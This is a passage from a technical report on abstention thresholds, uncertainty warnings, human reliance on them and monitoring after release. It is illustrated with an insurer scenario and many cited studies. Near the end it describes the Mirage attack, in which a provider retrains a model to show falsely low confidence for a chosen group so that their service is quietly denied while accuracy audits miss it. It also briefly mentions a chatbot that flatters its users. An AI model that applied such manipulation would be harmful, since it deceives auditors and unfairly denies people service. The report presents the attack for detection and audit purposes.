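The insurer may not need many labels to avoid this. Moon recalibrated the final version of OLMo 3, with a penalty of 3, on random subsets of the labelled training questions. The average score was below zero with 100 labels, 0.023 with 200 and 0.036 with all 2,540. A signal can therefore become useful on average with about 200 labels, but proving that the error rate stays below a limit takes a separate and usually larger test.

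### Training a model to follow thresholds

Moon also trained OLMo 3 to decide for itself whether to answer. In the training examples, it answered when recalibrated P(True) was above the stated threshold, either 50% or 90%, and otherwise said "I don't know". The trained model answered 31% of questions at 50% and almost none at 90%, as intended. But at a threshold of 30%, which wasn't used in training, it answered only 17%, when it should have answered more than at 50%.

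How often it abstained also depended on the prompt's wording. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to about 93%. A seemingly harmless change to a product's prompt could therefore eliminate nearly all of the product's abstentions.

Training with four thresholds instead of two helped. The model then answered 64%, 27% and 5% of questions at thresholds of 30%, 50% and 75%, and almost never reversed a decision. It also scored above zero at two thresholds it hadn't seen. But it failed the test Moon had fixed in advance, mainly because its decisions at new thresholds didn't match the rule that had produced its training examples. The request for a short reply again made it answer 93% of questions.

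Results differ between models. The same training with two thresholds raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at a penalty of 3 from −0.054 to 0.088, though Moon ran this only once. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that a single model trained for several penalties responded weakly to them. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, beat an external threshold when the penalty was high.

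### Whether trained abstention recognises errors better

A trained model may make fewer errors because it declines the right questions or because training has improved its answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separate these effects with an exact formula. If r₀ is the original error rate and c is coverage, the selective error rate is

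r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training corrects, divided by the number of questions the model still answers. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model would have answered wrongly, which corresponds to warning precision.

System A has an original error rate of 10%, coverage of 85% and a warning precision of 53%. Its warnings don't change its answers, so G_ans is zero:

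r = 0.10/0.85 − (0.15/0.85) × 0.53 = 0.118 − 0.094 = 0.024

If further training corrected 10 of A's 20 silent failures and changed nothing else, G_ans would be 10/850, or 0.012. The selective error rate would fall to 1.2%, although A would be no better at choosing what to decline.

Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to TruthRL, a method that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and -1 for an error. They compared it with the original model plus an external threshold at the same coverage, using three models and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the original model got wrong. A threshold on token probability reached 59.5%, but one on semantic entropy reached 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with an average G_ans of 5.1 percentage points.

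The formula scores declined questions using the original model's answers. A trained model might have answered some of those questions correctly if forced to, so G_dis doesn't fully measure how well the trained model detects its own errors. The comparison is still informative because both methods started from the same model.

If training mostly improves the answers, a developer could train for accuracy alone and add an abstention threshold afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a probe of the model's activations. At the same coverage, the probe's average selective error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other abstention training methods. The probe did better than TruthRL in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

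The separate threshold also gives the developer more control, because they can move it without retraining the model. By contrast, even retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining barely changed its coverage. But accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, so a developer who updates the model also has to refit the probe.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) also compared the two approaches, using Qwen3-14B. One used reinforcement learning to make the model choose between answering and abstaining. The other left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to judge its answers, using 8,000 examples from 2,000 questions. The study tested both at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which the reinforcement learning had not used.

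On TriviaQA, the selector answered 30.9% of questions with a selective error rate of 14.5%, while recalibrated P(True) from the original model answered 20.2% with an error rate of 23.0%. Changing the threshold alone would rarely both increase the share of questions answered and lower the error rate. The changes to reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain, but each run used only 504 questions, so a larger run might do better.

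The selector's advantage was smaller on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, where it beat recalibrated P(True) but scored worse than declining every question would have. Terven and colleagues had trained and calibrated it only on TriviaQA. They also graded answers by exact match, which can reject a correct answer that is worded differently, although a partial human check supported the TriviaQA result.

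For the insurer, a selector trained on its own policies is a better first choice than a prompt that asks the assistant to be 90% sure. The insurer can adjust the selector's threshold if the penalty for an error changes, and can see which answers the selector withheld. Training the assistant to abstain makes more sense if the penalty is high and fixed, but the insurer should then repeat the test after every change to the prompt, even one that seems to affect only the length of the reply.

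## Testing whether warnings improve people's decisions

If an insurer flags doubtful answers instead of withholding them, its employees must decide how to respond to each warning. They may ignore a warning, or reject a correct answer because of a false alarm. They may also treat unflagged answers as proven and stop checking them.

These reactions can cancel out the benefit of a good signal. Suppose employees would catch 30 of system A's 100 failures through their own checks without warnings. With warnings, they act on 25 of the 80 marked failures but catch only 2 of the 20 unmarked ones, because they trust unmarked answers. They now catch 27 failures, three fewer than before, although the warnings have a detection rate of 80%.

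### Why most warnings are false when failures are rare

The next table applies A's detection rate (80%) and false alarm rate (7.8%) to 10,000 outputs at three failure rates.

| Failure rate | Failures with a warning | False alarms | Warning precision | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 700 | 53% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 80 | 770 | 9% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 777 | 1% | 0.02% |

The signal is equally good in all three rows. But at a 1% failure rate there are 99 correct outputs for every failure, so false alarms on a small share of them make up most of the warnings. Keeping precision at 53% would require cutting A's false alarm rate to about 0.7%.

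A better model can make its warnings less believable. If an update cuts failures from 10% to 1% and leaves the detection and false-alarm rates unchanged, employees who used to find an error behind every second warning will find one behind every eleventh. The detection rate may also fall, since the remaining failures could be harder to recognise.

### Alert fatigue in hospitals

Many hospitals use prescribing software that warns doctors about allergies and harmful drug combinations. The review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes alert fatigue as doctors responding less to a type of alert as they see it repeatedly. In one study it covers, physicians at two university hospitals overrode 2,280 of 2,455 drug alerts, or 92.9%. In another, the override rate for allergy alerts at two large academic medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. *Effects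 of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* cites override rates of 49% to 96%.

A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are ignoring alerts they should follow. At a 1% failure rate, an employee who judged all of A's warnings correctly would override 91% of them. *Effects of workload* notes that overrides are often justified, but some have led to serious harm, including deaths. A tester therefore needs independent reviewers to judge whether each override was appropriate. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) examined this question using earlier studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

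Both hospital studies also relied on existing records, so they can't show what the doctors would have prescribed without alerts, or whether the rise between 2004 and 2013 came from fatigue or from changes in the alerts.

Different explanations of alert fatigue suggest different remedies. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), false alarms can make overriding alerts a habit, so clinicians miss the ones that matter. If so, removing false alarms should help. Another explanation is that clinicians receive too much information in too little time, in which case even accurate alerts add to the problem.

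### An experiment that isolates the effect of warnings

A tester can measure the effect of warnings by randomly assigning people to three groups that work on the same cases. One group works without AI, one sees the AI's outputs without warnings, and one sees the same outputs with warnings. The tester then compares the groups on four measures.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Errors accepted | Failures that people relied on ÷ all failures |
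| Right outputs rejected | Right outputs that people didn't use ÷ all right outputs |
| Time taken | Minutes per case, including any checks |
| Reliance on unwarned outputs | Share of unwarned outputs that people accepted, compared with the same outputs in the group without warnings |

The first two measures apply only to the groups with AI, so the tester should also compare the accuracy of final decisions in all three groups. Warnings could make a poor AI less harmful and still leave people worse off than they would be without the AI.

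The tester should randomise people, not individual outputs, because a warning on one output can change how someone treats the next. A useful fourth group would see as many warnings as the group with real warnings, but on randomly chosen outputs, as with system B. If its decisions improve just as much, the benefit comes from general caution and not from identifying errors.

Researchers often make half the AI's outputs wrong so that they have many failures to study. But at a 50% failure rate, 91% of A's warnings would mark actual failures, and participants could learn to trust the warnings more than they would at work. If 150 people each judged 20 outputs at A's usual failure rate of 10%, they would see 300 failures, only 60 of them unmarked, so a realistic test needs many more participants.

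### How expressions of uncertainty change reliance

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with 404 online participants. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For two of those groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but...").

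| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 104 | 92 | 94 |
| Correct final answers | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Agreement with the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 |

The AI without hedges made people slower and less accurate than having no AI. First-person hedges recovered most of the lost accuracy, but neither group with hedges scored higher than the group with no AI. General hedges had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. The difference between the two wordings wasn't significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better.

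The researchers placed the hedges at random, and a hedge therefore gave no indication of whether an answer was wrong. People in the first-person group were about equally accurate on answers with a hedge (75.7%) and without one (73.6%), so the hedges seem to have made them more careful with every answer. Comparing only those two figures would have missed most of the benefit.

The group with general hedges may have trusted unhedged answers slightly more, agreeing with 84.7% of them, compared with 80.9% in the group that saw no hedges. This is weak evidence because the estimates come from separate statistical models and Kim and colleagues did not test the difference. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges.

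More detailed warnings didn't help in a later trial. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on uncertain words.

Accuracy was between 61.7% and 65.7% in all four groups, with no significant differences in accuracy or time. Shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement appears to have risen for both right and wrong answers, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve. People may have agreed more because unshaded words looked safe, but the study didn't test this. Scores for each step reduced checking. People opened a linked source for 31.8% of questions with scores, compared with 55.7% without them. The paper's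 click rates vary between analyses, so the direction of this effect is more reliable than its size.

The scores came from the model's own probabilities and stated confidence, which are often too high on wrong answers, so a better signal might have given a better result. With only 48 people per group, the trial could also have missed a small improvement.

Hedges can help people find errors only if the model attaches them to doubtful answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that language models systematically fail to express their uncertainty, and that this may lead people to rely too much on wrong answers.

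### Showing or hiding a doubtful prediction

When a system hands a case to a person, it can show or hide its own prediction. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that an AI could not classify with enough certainty, 20 in each of four conditions. The figures for photographs shown with a prediction are calculated from the averages in the paper.

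| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice that the AI had deferred | 58.4% correct | About 56% correct |
| Notice that the AI had deferred | 61.9% correct | About 59% correct |

The notice helped, perhaps because people looked harder at photographs they expected to be difficult. Showing the AI's prediction reduced accuracy overall. Without the notice, showing a correct prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, while showing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points. The researchers had selected the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half of them.

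If those two effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would help whenever the AI was right on more than 63% of the cases it passed on to a person. Of the outputs that system A warns about, 47% are right at a failure rate of 10%, which favours hiding them, and 91% are right at a failure rate of 1%, which favours showing them. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will hold for other data and tasks, so a designer would have to measure both effects again.

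Hiding a prediction can also mislead people. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat simulated patients based on real cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which each needed a different treatment.

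The clinicians first treated three patients without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each clinician either to see all the AI's predictions for six more patients or to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. To imitate an imperfect warning, the researchers also hid some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those hidden. The results below cover only the conditions for which the system would hide its prediction.

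| | Correct treatment decisions | Unnecessary treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to the original level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments. They may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, or focused more on the conditions whose predictions they could still see. Every clinician in this group had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", so the explanation alone didn't prevent the problem.

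The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison between working with and without AI. A separate group that worked without AI throughout would have ruled this out. The comparison between the two AI groups is stronger because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random.

These results are evidence against the common shortcut of estimating a human-AI team's accuracy from decisions that people made on their own. Researchers using it here would have assumed 62% accuracy on the cases with hidden predictions, whereas the clinicians achieved 55%. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was.

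### Trusting outputs without a warning

Even experts often accept a wrong output when nothing marks it as doubtful. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment had no group with warnings, so it shows how much harm an unmarked error can do, but not whether warnings on other outputs would increase that harm.

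Labels on images provide more direct evidence. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people judged claims in social media posts, some of which had labels identifying their images as AI-generated. With labels in use, people were less likely to believe true claims beside AI-generated images and more likely to believe false claims beside human-made ones. The labels described only the image's origin, but people used them as evidence about whether the claim was true. An insurer's employees could make a similar mistake if a mark meant only that a search had failed and they assumed that unmarked answers were right.

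### Counting what one alert contributed

Few studies of systems in real use separate the effect of an alert from the rest of the AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) counted what followed each alert in PRAIM, a study at 12 German breast cancer screening sites. The alert, called a safety net, warned about the radiologist's reading rather than an AI output. If a radiologist read a mammogram as normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software marked the suspicious area and asked the radiologist to reconsider.

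| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Screened with AI support | 260,739 |
| AI score above the alert threshold | 3,959 |
| Alert shown after a normal reading | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for more tests | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Of the alerts radiologists saw, they rejected 52%, and only 9% led to a cancer diagnosis. That 9% precision is about the same as for A's warnings at a 1% failure rate. But the alerts appeared in fewer than one in 100 examinations, and the resulting diagnoses made up 12% of the 1,679 cancers found with AI support. Low precision can therefore be acceptable when alerts are rare, people can check them, and a missed failure is very harmful.

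According to Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists would have missed these 204 cancers without the alerts. But two radiologists read every examination, and one suspicious reading is enough to trigger a joint review, so a cancer would certainly have been missed only if the other radiologist also read the mammogram as normal. Radiologists may also have read less carefully the first time because they expected an alert to catch their mistakes. The counts can't show whether they did, and they don't yet show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were an early form that might never have harmed some women.

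The study also compared women screened with and without AI support. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and radiologists recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group. But radiologists chose when to use the AI software, and some used it mainly for examinations it had already tagged as normal. The researchers adjusted for this, but only random assignment would remove the risk of other hidden differences between the groups.

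This comparison can't isolate the effect of the alert either, because the AI also tagged 59% of examinations in the AI group as normal. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on those, compared with 30 seconds on examinations with neither a tag nor an alert. They still found 20 cancers among the tagged examinations. Follow-up over two to three years should help show how many they missed and whether the tag made them trust the AI too much.

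### Wording, numbers, placement and required action

General notices seem to affect people's opinions of an AI more than their behavior. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested permanent banners above a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. Among 2,610 participants, the two more explicit banners lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on how far people followed the chatbot's advice. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) collected 378 ratings of advice under different disclaimers, and trust averaged 3.94 out of 5. It did not measure whether people acted on the advice.

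Users can't tell from a permanent banner which answer to check. Putting the warning beside the doubtful answer instead seems reasonable, but neither study compared the two placements.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found only two studies that showed clinicians the AI's confidence as a number. In one, seeing the number improved diagnoses overall but made them worse when the AI was highly certain. The review also describes a study in which telling people what to do increased their agreement with the AI more than neutral information did. Phrasing a warning as an instruction may therefore get more people to act on it, including when it is a false alarm.

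PRAIM's software required radiologists to make their own reading first and then accept or reject each alert. Eisemann and colleagues argue that this order limits overreliance on the AI, but they had no comparison group that saw the alert first or could dismiss it without a decision. An insurer could test this by randomly assigning some employees to write down their own answer before seeing the assistant's, then comparing the errors each group accepts and the time each takes.

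## Checking that warnings keep working after release

A release test covers one version of a system on one set of cases. The results stop applying when users ask different questions, when the developer changes the model or the prompt, or when failures start to occur in cases that the signal doesn't detect. These changes can all happen without affecting average accuracy, so the insurer may not notice them.

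### Worse warnings at the same accuracy

Suppose a new version of system A corrects 40 of the 80 failures that carried warnings, but makes 40 new high-confidence errors. The corrected answers keep their warnings because their confidence stays low.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Outputs with a warning | 150 | 150 |
| Failures with a warning | 80 | 40 |
| Failures without a warning | 20 | 60 |
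| Detection rate | 80% | 40% |
| Selective error rate | 2.4% | 7.1% |

Accuracy and the number of warnings are the same as before, but an unmarked answer is now three times as likely to be wrong.

Real updates also replace old errors with new ones. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied questions that an old model answered correctly and its successor got wrong, using five pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the older models solved 43 to 125 of the problems Sheng and Lu counted, and each successor failed 10 to 17 of those.

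The new model's confidence predicted these errors best on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, measures of how far the new model's probabilities had moved from the old one's added useful information more often. No signal was best for every update, so a signal that worked for one version needs retesting on the next.

### Signals on changed inputs

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial photographs, then added synthetic clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. The first two rows below are averages across models and four image sets. The third is the excess AURC that a random ranking would have at the same accuracy.

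| | Original images | Clouds, level 3 | Clouds, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Excess AURC | 0.038 | 0.187 | 0.201 |
| Excess AURC of a random ranking | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

As the images got worse, the benefit of withholding the least confident 10% of outputs fell to about zero. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that abstention can't avoid errors made with high confidence. But part of the decline comes from the loss of accuracy. When a model is right 15% of the time, withholding a tenth of its outputs can raise accuracy to at most 16.7%, even if every withheld output is wrong. Confidence was about three-quarters of the way from a random ranking to a perfect one on the original images, half at level 3 and under a third at level 5. These fractions are rough because they use averages, but they suggest that the ranking got much worse but did not become useless.

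Recalibration on the original images didn't help. For models pre-trained on satellite or aerial images, expected calibration error at cloud level 3 was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on the original images.

Calibration on the original images was also a poor predictor of which models would stay calibrated under cloud. Models pre-trained on satellite or aerial images were initially about as well calibrated as models pre-trained on ordinary photographs, but became more overconfident as the images got worse. Their internal representations changed less, which may be why their confidence stayed high. That explanation is based on correlations, and real clouds may have different effects from synthetic ones.

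### Thresholds on changed data

A threshold that passed a careful test can still fail on new data, as Moon's did when moved from TriviaQA to PopQA. Kotte's transfers between datasets exceeded their error limit just as often with thresholds that adjusted as graded answers arrived as with fixed ones. The models were wrong on roughly 40% to 84% of the new cases, so any threshold would have had difficulty keeping errors within the limit.

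Thresholds transferred better in other studies. *CARE* (2026) set thresholds for detecting omissions in medical summaries and moved them between datasets. In 19 of 20 transfers the error rate stayed within the 15% limit, and in the other it was 15.5%. The thresholds had kept errors well below the limit on the original data, which left a margin for harder cases. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) found error rates broadly near their targets after moving thresholds from one set of long factual answers to another. In both studies the original guarantee did not cover the new data, so these results are encouraging only for similar changes in data.

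An abstention rule can stay within an error limit on average but exceed it in some environments. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested abstention rules for language models in nine changed environments, with three runs in each and a 10% limit on the error rate. One rule averaged error rates of 6.4% and 4.8% on two models but exceeded the limit in 5 and 3 of the 27 tests, respectively. A second rule averaged 5.2% and exceeded the limit in 4. A method with 90% confidence could fail about three of 27 tests even if the data had not changed, so the excess over that number is small.

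The limit can also break when no type of question gets harder. In the insurer's earlier test, 12 of 300 unmarked answers about flood cover were wrong, compared with 11 of the other 3,000. If a storm raises flood cover's share of unmarked answers from 9% to 30%, the expected error rate becomes

0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 0.37% = 1.5%

which is above the insurer's 1% limit.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found that a single threshold exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. They then set separate thresholds for questions grouped by subject and difficulty. For two of three models, this eliminated violations in 500 trials on a set of science questions, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set, the same two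 models either declined every question or still slightly exceeded the limit in one group.

### Gaps between groups

A stricter threshold can raise average accuracy while making answers less reliable for some people. In this invented example, a system withholds its 140 least confident answers.

| | Right before | Withheld | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 810 of 900 (90%) | 50 right, 50 wrong | 760 of 800 (95%) |
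| Small group | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 right, 20 wrong | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Everyone | 850 of 1,000 (85%) | 70 right, 70 wrong | 780 of 860 (91%) |

In both groups, half the withheld answers were right. Withholding such answers raises the accuracy of the remaining ones when most of a group's answers are right, and lowers it when most are wrong.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, for confidence distributions with certain symmetric shapes. They also tested models on five datasets of images and text. For a model classifying whether one sentence followed from another, withholding the least confident half of its answers raised accuracy on the rest from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. For a model classifying hair colour in photographs, withholding more answers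 lowered accuracy in the worst group.

The worst groups had an unusually large share of confident errors, which can arise when a model relies on a shortcut. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube in an X-ray. It can then confidently miss the fluid in patients without a tube, who may still be undiagnosed. Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to minimise the error in the worst group, after which abstention helped every group. This method requires group labels for the training data, which developers don't always have.

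Some groups also get fewer answers. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes this to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a study of models that predict students' performance, abstention rates ranged from 19% to 22% across gender categories. They varied more by school year, at 15–18% in years 5 to 8 and 22–29% in years 9 to 11. An audit by gender alone would have missed that difference.

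Equal coverage wouldn't be enough either, because error rates can still differ between groups. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) used abstention to improve income predictions overall. But the share of high earners that the system wrongly classified as low earners differed by up to 40 percentage points between white men and Black women.

Changing the confidence signal can narrow a coverage gap between groups, but it may increase errors. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three image models on photographs of birds against land or water backgrounds. They measured confidence as the difference between the two highest class scores and set each threshold so that the model answered about 80% of images. In the group the models answered least often, coverage was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall figure, partly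 because the score difference depended on whether the background suited the bird.

Using only the highest score cut this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall selective error rate by about 2 points. On photographs of everyday objects in six settings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points. Sahoo and colleagues also compared this change with adding random noise to the original signal, which evens out coverage by making the signal less informative. For one of the three models, the noise did at least as well on both coverage and errors. A designer who plans to adopt a signal because it treats groups more equally should run this comparison first.

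### Auditing unmarked outputs

The insurer's specialists already see every question that gets a warning, so their findings are a convenient source of labels, but they don't include silent failures, which occur in outputs without warnings. Specialists would find 80 failures among system A's 150 warnings whether the other 850 outputs contained 20 failures or 200.

The insurer therefore needs to draw a random sample of unmarked answers and have people check them against the policies. Complaints are no substitute, because customers report only the errors they notice.

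If the insurer checks 300 unmarked answers and finds no failures, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, using the exact binomial bound at 95% confidence. With 340 unmarked answers a day, that would be about three wrong answers a day. The uncertainty is greater for small groups. If 27 of the 300 answers concern flood cover, the error rate for flood cover could be as high as 10%.

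Regular audits need a rule for when to act. If the insurer checks 300 answers a month and retests the system after finding five or more failures, a system with a true failure rate of 0.5% will trigger a retest in about 2% of months. If the rate rises to 2%, each audit has a 72% chance of triggering one. Checking more answers would catch smaller increases. The insurer can also oversample important groups if it weights the results as in the original test set.

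### Faster checks and late labels

The warning rate is available immediately and needs no labels. If a system receives 400 independent questions a day and normally warns on 15% of them, its weekly rate should usually be between 13% and 17%. A rate outside that range is a reason to investigate, but a normal rate doesn't prove that the warnings work, since the new version of system A gave exactly as many warnings as the old one.

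Input checks can also give an early alarm. *Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a system that inspects car welds from photographs, with a monitor that warns when an image is blurred or has unusual brightness. An independent laboratory tested the monitor on 11,000 images. The monitor caught 90% to 100% of the images with medium or severe noise, but gave many false alarms. The laboratory didn't record whether the inspection model misjudged each weld, so these figures don't measure how often the monitor catches the model's errors.

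Kaakai and Raffi also recommend that a monitor should not fail for the same reasons as the model it checks. A monitor based on the model's own confidence risks doing so. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses such a monitor to decide when to adjust a model to new questions. The monitor tracks the entropy of the model's output probabilities and applies the Page–Hinkley test, which adds up deviations from the running average and signals a change when the total moves far enough. The insurer could use a similar alarm to start an extra audit, but the alarm might not go off if the model made new errors with unchanged confidence.

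Some labels arrive months later, for instance when a claim shows that an answer about cover was wrong, and the earliest labels may be unrepresentative. If 120 of March's 300 sampled answers have labels and six are failures, the observed error rate is 5%. Once the other 180 are labelled, the rate could be anywhere from 2% to 62%. The insurer should group results by the date of the answer, report how many labels are missing, and wait a fixed period before comparing months.

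| What to track | When to retest | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model, prompt, search or documents | Before each change goes live | Changes that a supplier doesn't announce |
| Inputs | A new type of question appears, or the mix shifts substantially | New errors on familiar questions |
| Warning rate | The weekly rate leaves the range of 13% to 17% | New errors that leave the number of warnings unchanged |
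| Monthly audit of 300 unmarked answers | Five or more are failures | Rare failures and errors in small groups |
| Late outcomes | The error rate for a complete month exceeds 1% | Errors that nobody discovers |

A retest runs the system again on labelled questions, including recent ones, and checks the signal and the threshold. Until the system passes, the insurer can return to the previous version or send more questions to specialists.

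### Estimating errors without labels

The simplest way to estimate the error rate of unmarked answers without labels is to use the system's confidence. If these answers have an average confidence of 98% and the confidence is calibrated, about 2% are wrong. But calibration can fail when the inputs change. For the satellite-trained models in Lehmann and colleagues' tests, this method could have overstated accuracy by up to 40 percentage points at cloud level 3.

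A second method reweights old labelled results to match the new mix of questions, as in the flood cover calculation. It assumes that the error rate within each group stays the same, so it fails if the insurer rewrites its flood policies. It also can't estimate errors on types of questions that are missing from the old data.

A third method compares two models' answers. If the models are equally accurate and are never wrong on the same question, each disagreement means that one of them is wrong. A disagreement rate of 6% then implies that each model is wrong 3% of the time. If both also give the same wrong answer to another 2% of questions, each model's true error rate is 5%, but the disagreement rate is still 6%.

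All three methods fail when the right answer changes without any sign in the data they use. Suppose the insurer raises an excess from £250 to £300 but forgets to update the assistant's documents. Customers ask the same questions, and the models still all answer £250 with high confidence. Only a check against the current policy would find the error, so the insurer still needs audits, though estimates made without labels can help it decide when to run them.

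### False uncertainty as a way to deny service

A provider can also misuse abstention deliberately. A lender that wants to avoid certain applicants could make its model output artificially low confidence for them, then send them through a long manual review that discourages them without an explicit refusal.

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows how a provider could do this. Its attack, Mirage, retrains a model so that the class probabilities for a chosen group become nearly equal, with the right class still slightly ahead. The answers remain correct, but a confidence threshold withholds them. These are two of the paper's five tests.

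| | Images of willow trees | Certain loan applicants under 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Accuracy on all data, before and after | 83.98%, 83.92% | 91.71%, 91.78% |
| Expected calibration error, before and after | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.009, 0.029 |
| Calibration gap at the targeted confidence level, after | 0.58 | 0.11 |

An audit of accuracy would miss the attack, which leaves the model far more accurate than its confidence suggests at one level of the scale. The proposed defence checks for such gaps using labelled reference data supplied by an auditor. The provider runs the model on the data, then uses a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that the gap between confidence and accuracy is below an agreed limit at every confidence level. The auditor can check this proof without trusting the provider's figures or seeing the model.

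The proof took 0.42 seconds per record for the loan model, but an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 GB of communication per image for a face model. At that rate, checking 1,000 images would take almost four days. The reference data must also include enough people from the targeted group, or the gap won't appear. A failed check is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove misconduct, because models can become miscalibrated by accident.

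An auditor who can see the withheld answers can run a simpler test by comparing false alarm rates between groups. The altered model was still right on 92% of the willow images, so withholding nearly all of them would give that group a false alarm rate close to 100%.

### Rules and guidance

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. They must also collect and analyse performance data after release and design the system so that people can oversee it and disregard its outputs. The Act doesn't specify a detection rate or a selective error rate, so a provider could report accuracy in detail without showing that its warnings work.

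These duties don't apply yet. Under the new dates, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). The Act's list includes pricing for life and health insurance, but an assistant that only answers questions about policies probably falls outside it.

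The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set objectives for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The second issue of its *Concept Paper* covers safety assessment, human factors, and the management of errors and failures, and includes a camera-based landing system as a use case. EASA presented the objectives as a first usable set, not definitive guidance, and planned to develop formal rules from the paper.

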